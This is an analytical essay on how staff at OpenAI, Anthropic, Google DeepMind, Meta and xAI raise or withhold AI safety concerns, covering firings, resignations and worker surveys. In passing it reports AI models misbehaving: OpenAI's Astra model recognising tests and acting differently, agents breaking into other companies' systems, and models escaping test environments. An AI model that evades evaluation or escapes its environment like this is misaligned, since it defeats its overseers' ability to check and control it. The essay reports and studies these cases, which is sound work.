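| September 1 | The Information, a technology news site, reports concerns that OpenAI's Astra model is harder to monitor |
| September 12 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises outside evaluators continuing access |
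| Late September | OpenAI cancels the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers |
| October 3 | David Robinson, who oversaw launch safety reports, explains his resignation in The Atlantic |
| October 7 | An unnamed research leader tells staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
| October 8 | The three researchers publish a letter |
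| October 9 | OpenAI replies in public |

The Journal's first article did not name anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the early coverage, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal later cited anonymous sources who identified the three as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The researchers say they did not give the news to the media.

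### Two accounts of the dismissals

Korbak and Balesni both worked on *monitorability*, here meaning how well people can check what an AI model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang co-led a program on safety cases, written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

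Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, address three groups with responsibility for safety at the company. Their letter and their posts on X give this account:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property. He removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
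| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The October 7 memo said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out."

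The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. The letter calls the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and says OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". It claims that Korbak made every effort to follow them "as they then stood", which doesn't rule out that he broke a rule that was new or badly explained. A dated, written policy that forbade what he did would make OpenAI's account much stronger. The researchers' account would be much stronger if OpenAI wrote the policy afterward, or if his managers had approved similar messages before.

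OpenAI and the researchers also seem to mean different things by raising a concern. OpenAI can truthfully say it never punishes anyone for voicing a worry and still dismiss someone for how they shared information about it. The researchers regard close work with outside experts as part of raising concerns properly. An employee who reads only OpenAI's statement would learn that she may object to a launch, but not whether she may show METR the test result that made her object.

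Both accounts could be partly true. A company may punish a real violation that it would have overlooked in a less inconvenient employee. To find out, an investigator would need to compare these three with other employees who had shared similar information or opened an email they shouldn't have.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing CNBC, notes that all three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing development. The timing alone is weak evidence that these posts led to their dismissals. 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition, so public support for slowing down was probably not enough to get someone dismissed. Korbak and Balesni stood out for how closely they worked with other organizations. Their dismissals are therefore much stronger evidence about the risk of answering an email from METR than about the risk of signing a petition.

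Competition may have contributed even if nobody at OpenAI wanted to punish dissent. Balesni was working on commitments by several companies to keep their models monitorable. The companies' researchers probably have to discuss how their models work to agree on such commitments, and a rival could use some of those details to catch up. A company that guards its lead closely may therefore be more likely to see this kind of safety work as leaking.

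### What OpenAI has not disclosed

As of October 11, Bot Mutiny had found no outside review of either account. OpenAI had not said publicly:

- what information the three had mishandled, or which organization had received it;
- which policies they had broken;
- how it protects employees who raise safety concerns, though TechCrunch had asked.

OpenAI's statements about METR were also slightly inconsistent. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told other reporters that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implied that such sharing was part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

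OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of this private. Employers rarely publish evidence against former staff, and describing the information could reveal the secret OpenAI was trying to protect. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July after serving as its chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought that whether such damaging action was justified depended heavily on the type of information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. OpenAI could also publish the rule without the evidence.

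Vague explanations for dismissals can silence other employees even if the dismissals were fair. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to send a worrying result to an outside evaluator. She puts the benefit, *p* × *H*, at 20 points, the usual trouble it will cause her at 5, and the harm of losing her job at 400.

| What she knows about the rules | Her estimated chance of dismissal | *C* | What she does |
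|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has said exactly what the three did wrong, and she isn't doing it | 0.5% | 7 | Sends the result |
| OpenAI has said only that they broke the rules | 5% | 25 | Keeps it to herself |

In this invented case, OpenAI hasn't threatened her and may want her to send the result. She keeps it to herself because she can't tell whether she's allowed to share it. The letter makes a similar argument and asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

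The evidence that OpenAI's staff have become afraid to speak is weak. Korbak and colleagues say this has happened, but they had just lost their jobs and had an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. No one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff before and after October 1. At least one OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, still commented publicly on Robinson's essay two days after the Journal's report.

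OpenAI says it agrees with all three of the letter's main recommendations: bringing in outside auditors, keeping advanced models monitorable and supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The letter quotes "Jakub", apparently chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". So the argument is mostly about who may discuss the danger, and with whom, rather than whether it exists. At NASA before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers and engineers disagreed about the danger itself.

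### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its preparedness framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method the company calls *iterative deployment*. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting larger as the systems become more capable.

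The first part is nearly true by definition, because a company that relies on failures to learn which safeguards it needs will have some failures. That is acceptable when a failure is small, easy to notice and possible to undo, as when a chatbot gives a rude answer. Robinson's conclusion depends on the second part, that the failures grow.

As an invented example, suppose the worst likely failure of each new model does twice as much damage as that of the model before. By the 12th launch, it would do 2,048 times as much damage as at the first. If better safeguards halved the chance of such a failure each time, the expected damage would stay the same. But the company would face a tiny chance of an enormous disaster instead of frequent small ones, so it would have fewer failures to learn from, and each would do far more damage.

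Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that releasing weaker models first lets a company find problems while they are still small. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article about the essay, reports that roon, a prominent commentator on X, called the method a huge success. The article, which is dramatic in tone, also reports that Achiam agreed with Robinson's main criticism. He thought practices that were good enough to prevent serious accidents a year earlier were no longer good enough.

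Robinson's examples come from the summer of 2026. According to 新智元, he wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. The warning didn't depend on anyone's courage. The problem was that training continued by default, whereas a Toyota assembly line stops unless someone resolves the issue.

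He also doubted that safety tests could show whether a model would behave well in use, since it may recognize a test and act differently. 新智元 adds that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, similarly could not determine from Astra's good behavior in tests whether the model was safe, because Astra so often recognized that it was being tested and Apollo had so little time.

When tests are this inconclusive, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. If it falls on the doubters, a researcher who suspects that Astra is behaving well only because it is being tested is in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly the night before the Challenger launch.

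Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Commenting on Robinson's essay, Barak pointed out that aviation learned its safety lessons from accidents, when the industry was moving slowly enough to absorb them, and that AI is moving too fast to do the same. That supports Robinson's view that trial and error is now too dangerous, but it also means that experts in other industries learned much of what they know that way.

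Robinson also thought companies should develop new science that would ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and do this before building significantly more capable systems. He thought OpenAI's schedule didn't allow time for that.

### Why sprinting rules out large changes

Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." According to 新智元, he also said people were so busy that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, so he was criticizing the pace of work more than the people.

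Twelve launches in at most three and a half years is an average of at least one every three and a half months. If a thorough change to how the company tests its models would take six months, there is never a good time to start, because another launch will always come before the change is finished. Nokia's managers put off large repairs because of false forecasts, but OpenAI's launches really were close together, so even honest forecasts wouldn't solve the problem.

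This affects which concerns people raise. In another example with invented numbers, a researcher can ask for either of two changes, and she would lose 8 points of goodwill for each request.

| Request | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | *C* | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust one safeguard before the launch | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | Asks |
| Delay two launches to rebuild the testing | 2% | 300 | 6 | 8 | Doesn't ask |

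If her colleagues reason the same way, nobody will ask for the change that would prevent the most harm. OpenAI will still receive plenty of safety requests and grant most of them, so its records will look good, and a survey may find that people feel comfortable speaking up.

Short tenures may make this worse. Robinson said he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. New employees are less likely to know that the company once worked differently or that someone raised the same concern two years ago. The resignations since 2024 only partly explain the short tenures, because rapid hiring also lowers the average. If a company doubles its staff every year, only about 9% of employees will have been there for at least three and a half years, even if nobody leaves.

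### How much of this was silence?

Leike says he spoke up, and the three dismissed researchers did too. Robinson's case is less clear. Reuters and Constantin describe his criticism of OpenAI's pace, but neither describes him taking a specific warning to a manager who rejected it. He had more influence than most employees, since he helped write the framework. According to 新智元, he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on September 10, so he seems to have been trying to improve the reports until shortly before he left.

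His complaint is therefore mostly about *p*. He could say a great deal about risk in a launch report, but such a report describes the risks of a decision the company has largely made. He wanted time, which better protection from retaliation would not have given him. Leike's complaint was similar. Robinson eventually concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

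The dismissals may have given the people who remain at OpenAI another reason to fear speaking up. Wang told them that they "could be next, without being told why". If she is right, OpenAI's safety researchers face both a low *p* and a higher *C*.

Some people online questioned the motives of those who leave. 爱范儿 describes a proposal that anyone who publicly resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Critics joked that people discover their moral compass once they no longer need to work. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to help him deal with the attention.

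Money could well explain when people speak, but it doesn't make what they say false. An employee who has already sold shares has less to lose, so *C* is lower. If the critics are right about the incentives, employees who still depend on their shares may have the same doubts and not mention them, which is more troubling. Disclosure would be useful for a different reason, because it could show whether those who speak out are mainly people with little money at stake.

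### The launch that OpenAI canceled

OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra just before these events, on the eve of its September 29 developer conference. Constantin reports that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

The cancellation is substantial evidence that shipping did not always come first, because dropping a major product the night before its own conference meant giving up publicity and disappointing customers. Such a visible response to a safety problem could also persuade employees to report the next one. NASA and Boeing had chances to make a similar decision but did not.

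Constantin does not report who brought the test results to OpenAI's executives, or whether anyone argued for launching anyway. If the company had decided in advance that a failed test would stop the launch, nobody needed much courage, which is how such a system should work. But the cancellation would then be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a researcher whose doubts no test covers. If an employee had to persuade reluctant executives, the cancellation would be better evidence that OpenAI listens.

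The company also had commercial reasons for caution. After a summer in which its agents had broken into other companies' systems, launching a model known to have failed safety tests could have been disastrous for its reputation. In line with the expectation about competition, this risk gives executives good reason to act on a fault that could embarrass them within weeks, but less reason to act on a slow decline in monitorability, particularly if every rival's models are getting harder to monitor too.

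In response to Robinson's essay, an OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The statement gives no example of a paused run, so it is hard to judge how often this happens, how long a pause lasts or who can order one. The run that Robinson described did end early, but only after an alarm had been sounding for hours. Stopping a model that is already misbehaving is different from pausing because someone has a doubt.

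A spokesperson also said that OpenAI was tightening security in its research systems, improving how it monitors its models as they run, and working more with outside testers. On September 9, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the foundation that oversees it. 新智元 reports that he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. It also reports that he had warned of a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. His appointment gave employees at least one person in a powerful position who already took such concerns seriously.

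The dismissed researchers sent their letter to that committee, among others. They feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI denies any such plan, and in September Altman promised evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, a promise specific enough to check. But evaluators will learn less from records if the employees who understand those records are afraid to talk to them.

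## Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Researchers have also left OpenAI's rivals and criticized them in public. Anthropic, whose founders quit OpenAI in 2021, presents itself as the more careful company. Google develops AI at its Google DeepMind laboratory, Meta owns Facebook and makes the Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok. People who left these companies describe different obstacles to raising concerns. At Anthropic, the main obstacle may be a belief that many staff share.

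### Why a careful company might race

Many people at Anthropic think the technology they are building could be catastrophic. They argue for building it on the grounds that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever one company decides. A company with the most capable models can study new dangers early, set standards for others to copy and get a hearing from governments. If it slows down alone, it loses that influence and a less careful rival takes the lead. They conclude that the company should stay at the frontier, at least until everyone agrees to slow down together.

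Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped this commitment but didn't lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and that falling behind would be bad for safety.

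Whether slowing down would help depends largely on how much more dangerous the rivals are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company has a 60% chance of building the first extremely powerful system, and that a three-month delay would cut this to 40%. Its system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival's a 15% chance. Without the delay, the overall chance of disaster is 12%. The delay makes the world safer only if the extra work brings the risk from the careful company's system below 7.5%. But if the rival's system is no more dangerous than the careful company's, any improvement justifies the delay.

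Employees can't easily check how careless a rival is, and their company has an interest in assuming the worst. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The example also assumes that the rival's risk stays at 15% whatever the careful company does. If the careful company's releases make the rival hurry, staying ahead also makes the rival's system more dangerous.

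Most safety concerns would delay work by less than three months. A researcher who wants two more days to check a test result is unlikely to lose the company its lead. But a colleague can still use the argument against her, because 45 delays of two days would add up to three months.

### What the argument could do to a warning

The argument could encourage people to speak up. If a company exists to make AI safe, an employee who points out a danger is helping it succeed, and managers have less reason to treat her as disloyal. Such a company probably also attracts people who feel obliged to raise concerns, and research links that feeling of obligation to speaking up.

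It could also keep them quiet. When managers at Boeing refused to pause production, they talked about suppliers, airlines and the share price, so it was fairly clear that they were weighing safety against money. At Anthropic, a manager who wants to launch on time can say that a delay would itself be dangerous. A conscientious employee would then find it much harder to dismiss *D*, the harm a delay would do.

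Dropping the commitment to pause may have made it even harder for an Anthropic employee to raise a safety concern. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards weren't ready could point to the company's own promise. Now she may have to argue that a pause is worth the risk of falling behind, a risk nobody can measure. A commenter on the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. If that is accurate, some staff had put a lot of trust in a promise that the company later withdrew. Still, they may be better off knowing that Anthropic won't pause alone than relying on a promise it would have broken.

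Anthropic's risk reports give some evidence of how it handles internal criticism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models would act harmfully on their own. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by two named employees and one by METR. For a later report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let its internal stress-testing team and other technical staff see passages that it withheld from the public.

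These practices let many employees check the company's reasoning, and people can evidently put unwelcome findings in writing. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* notes that the company's safety report on Opus 4.6, its latest model in February 2026, found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse". But Anthropic planned to publish that report shortly after the launch, and employees who can read a report can't necessarily delay a model. A record of the objections staff raised before launches, and of what managers did about them, would be better evidence.

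### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. The American Bazaar reports that he wrote in his public letter that he had often found it difficult at Anthropic to "truly let our values govern our actions." He also wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most."

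Sharma's letter could describe competition muting concerns at a company that cares about safety, but it is too vague to tell. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked it as "extreme vagueposting". "Pressures" could mean that managers overruled a warning about a dangerous model, or that a busy team had to choose between two worthwhile projects. Sharma also listed successes, including defenses against bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use, so the company acted on at least some of his team's work.

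Coxon resigned that September. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). CTech reports that he called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

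Coxon was describing people who go along with the race because they believe in it, so protecting them from retaliation wouldn't change their behavior. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he thought the argument for racing was influential but unconvincing, and weak evidence about what happens when someone at Anthropic reports a fault.

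The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic may be more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and was one of the two internal reviewers of its 2025 risk report, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

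All three used their own names while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. So staff apparently don't expect severe punishment for saying that AI may kill everyone. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warns of the dangers of AI, so an employee who does the same is largely agreeing with him. An employee who says that next week's model isn't ready would be opposing a planned release, and could face worse consequences.

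By September 9, Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon's resignation. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an earlier statement that the company was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." That summer, Anthropic had paused some evaluations after its models broke out of test environments. Some of its co-founders had signed the July petition for slower development, which fits the view that a careful company should slow down only when others do too.

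### A Google researcher's attempts to be heard

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of whom Alex Turner, a research scientist there, tried to persuade before he resigned in 2026. It is about government contracts rather than a launch. He wanted Google to stop serving immigration agencies, and then to refuse any military contract that would allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

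| Date in 2026 | What Turner did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, at the suggestion of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | None of them replied |
| Late February | Organized a petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal, with about 250 signatures | Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was resisting similar demands from the Pentagon |
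| March | Wrote memos urging Google's lawyers to file a brief too | Google didn't file one |
| March | Warned senior employees that Google was likely to give in | They had assured him that it wouldn't, and he doesn't think he changed their minds |
| April | Sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight | Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never told him what they thought of it |
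| April | Signed a letter to Google's chief executive with more than 600 others | Google signed a deal allowing "any lawful government purpose" |

Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Under the contract, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But Google has no veto over lawful government decisions, and Turner considers the restriction non-binding.

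He doesn't describe anyone threatening him for any of this, even for bypassing his manager to message the head of his company. His difficulty was much like Ed Pierson's at Boeing. People with power received his concerns, sometimes politely, and then mostly didn't answer. In the formula's terms, *C*, the personal cost of speaking, and *p*, the chance of changing the outcome, both seem to have been fairly low.

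Turner thought *p* depended heavily on who was objecting. He guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit but might give way to one person it couldn't easily replace, so he concentrated on Dean. He also worried that a group of senior employees would split if Google offered some of them large bonuses to stay, because none could be sure the others would refuse.

Turner's account warrants some caution because he left out most of what people told him privately and, as he warns, readers can't verify his descriptions of those conversations. He infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have argued hard in private and lost. Internal objections also sometimes work at Google. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner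 quotes. Turner's own efforts may have had some effect too, since the New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on the court brief made some officials wary of the company.

Hassabis has defended working with governments. He said in an interview that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He denied that Google's principles had changed and said that benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner points out that Google removed explicit bans on weapons and surveillance work from those principles in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

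Hassabis once tried and failed to get Google to grant DeepMind independent oversight. He later said that it was better to build trust and be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Anthropic makes a similar case for staying at the frontier, though Hassabis's argument applies to one person inside a company. Turner replies that Hassabis's seat at the table produced no binding limits in this contract. We don't know how much worse the terms would have been without Hassabis. But people who stay to keep their influence can always find a reason to save it for a more important dispute, and may never use it.

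### Competition inside Meta

Accounts from Meta are more about competition between employees than about the race with other companies. In July 2025 Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who worked on Llama, resigned and shared an essay with his colleagues. "We are in a culture of fear," he wrote, according to NDTV's *Metastatic Cancer* (2025), which takes its title from his description of Meta's culture. He also claimed he had yet to meet anyone in Meta's generative AI group who truly enjoyed being there (*Meta researcher criticizes company’s AI culture in scathing essay* (2025)).

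Joshua Saxe's *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* (2026) gives a more mixed account of his three years and seven months working on AI security there. He says Meta measured everything its employees did and pushed out about 20% of them in a year. Colleagues avoided people who were failing and stopped inviting them to meetings. After Saxe gave away his projects and struggled to find new ones, his manager signaled that he might lose his job, and Saxe cried in a Saturday meeting. He counted the days until each batch of his shares vested.

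But Saxe also says that any engineer could give "blunt, polite feedback about anything to anyone", though how far it spread depended somewhat on prestige, connections and rank. He started security work on Llama by reading the team's internal posts and messaging its members. His performance rating was always "greatly exceeds", and he had just been promoted when he left to start a company, so his criticism would be hard to dismiss as a grudge.

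The two men worked in different parts of Meta for much of their time there, and fear can vary a lot between teams. Constant measurement could also suppress warnings, even in a company where people speak bluntly. Suppose an engineer who normally works 45 hours a week would need 30 hours to find out whether an odd test result matters, and nobody measures that work. She would lose two-thirds of a week's measured output by investigating. She may decide not to investigate even if she doesn't fear her manager's anger, and so never have a clear warning to give.

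That is an inference, because Saxe doesn't describe anyone withholding a safety concern about a model, and the quoted parts of Blankevoort's essay are about morale. The evidence about safety warnings at Meta's AI group is therefore thin. A separate dispute over child safety in virtual reality is better documented. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a whistleblower says six current and former Meta researchers gave sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. A Meta spokesperson said their disclosure was "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative."

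### Who blocked safety work at xAI?

In February 2026 The Verge quoted two anonymous former xAI employees. One called safety a "dead org" at the company. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a kind of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* says staff were also frustrated by Grok's failure to catch up with its rivals. Both articles, like many others, rely on The Verge's interviews, so the wide coverage adds no evidence beyond what those two people said.

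Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he proposed. Ba allegedly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

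Kim's lawsuit says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions, whereas one of the unnamed employees blames Musk. Musk may have wanted tests for some dangers while objecting to limits on what Grok could say. If Ba was the obstacle, Kim needed a way to reach Musk, and the presentation might have provided one. Nobody else at xAI was likely to overrule Musk if he was the obstacle.

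Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Ba led both research and safety efforts at xAI. The person responsible for progress would therefore also have judged objections that might slow it down. Ba left in February 2026 with a friendly public message.

Kim has an interest in his version of events. He is seeking damages, and he filed the lawsuit just after becoming president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut. But he gives dates and names the person who he says rejected his proposals. If the case proceeds, lawyers may be able to obtain xAI's internal messages and question witnesses under oath. xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

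Musk said that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that he responded to criticism of xAI's safety work by saying that everyone's job is safety. That can work if someone is also responsible for responding to concerns, as team leaders are at Toyota. Otherwise, an xAI employee with a concern may not know who has to respond to it.

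### What resignation letters can't show

People who resign in public are unrepresentative of a company's staff. They may be more worried or angrier than their colleagues, or better able to afford to quit. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers, and 50 at one and 400 at the other are withholding a serious concern. If only the boldest write public letters, each company might see two a year. The company where more people are afraid to speak might even see fewer, just as the punitive hospital units in Edmondson's study detected fewer errors.

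Employees waiting for shares to vest may not leave at all, and those who leave with valuable shares may soften a letter to protect the share price. Axios reports that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and that Coxon left two months too early to receive any. Because he gave up money to leave, his claim that his warning was sincere is more believable. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company as well.

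Contracts can also restrict what people say after they leave, so a friendly farewell may be poor evidence of what they think of the company. In the week that Sharma resigned, Ba and another xAI co-founder, Tony Wu, posted amicable farewells, while other former employees said anonymously that the company did no safety work. The co-founders may have been happy with xAI or had reasons to be polite.

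The attention a letter gets does not show whether it is accurate. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mainly due to timing, since the public had turned against data centers by September 2026. He also notes that people tend to find a claim more plausible when they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

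Few people who resign say whom they warned and what answer they got, and this is the most serious gap in what we know about silence. A letter saying that a company puts speed before safety could come from someone whose manager ignored five detailed warnings, or from someone who never gave one. The company would need to improve how it listens in the first case, and find out what kept the person quiet in the second. Turner's table of failed attempts shows that he did warn people, but he can't tell us how many of his colleagues had the same objection and never wrote to anyone.

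## What surveys and interviews of AI workers show

Turner's colleagues who stayed silent wrote no resignation letters, so the only way to count them is to ask. Academics, campaigners and a marketing agency have all surveyed or interviewed people who build AI. None of them started with a full list of staff at a frontier AI developer, so how they found their respondents matters a great deal.

### The 82% figure

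*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54%, it had happened more than once.

The survey question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, although the headline is about safety. An engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a model's accuracy therefore counts the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so some of the silence may have been about marketing claims.

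The figure also includes anyone who has kept quiet even once. Suppose an employee has one concern a month and a 95% chance of raising each one. After 33 months, there is an 82% chance that she has kept quiet at least once and a 50% chance that she has done so more than once. Both numbers are close to the survey's, although she almost always speaks up. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, which weren't about AI, the equivalent figure was 85%.

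"AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or anyone whose employer sells software that includes a chatbot. A marketing agency also benefits from a surprising result, which doesn't make the result wrong but is a good reason to check the sample and the full questionnaire before relying on it. The survey supports the claim that many people in AI jobs remember holding something back, but it can't show how many safety warnings people withhold at frontier AI developers, or whether AI workers are less likely to speak up than other workers.

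Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing shares or the right to them. An employer that promises not to punish an employee still can't guarantee that other companies will hire her. Milder damage to reputation may matter too. In a podcast summarized by Qureshi, an observer of AI researchers says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The fear about shares fits the research on stock options and financial misconduct.

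These answers can't show that fear matters more than futility, because the question was about staying quiet when speaking up felt risky. An employee who stayed quiet only because she expected no one to listen could truthfully have answered no.

### What researchers worry about

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people and concludes that researchers are mostly not concerned about an existential threat from AI. These results are compatible, because a researcher can want slower development to limit job losses or fraud without expecting human extinction.

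Neither result shows how often people raise safety concerns at work. If 60% of a company's researchers favor slowing down, they may not have told any manager, which may be a serious problem. They may also have told their managers repeatedly and lost the argument, or they may be worried about other companies' models and have nothing to report about their own.

A survey of software developers comes a little closer to measuring behavior. Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo used answers that 421 developers gave in 2024. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. But regret can come long after a project ends, so some of them may have had no concern to raise while they could still have changed the project.

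### One engineer, two answers

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, what they did about those concerns and what happened.

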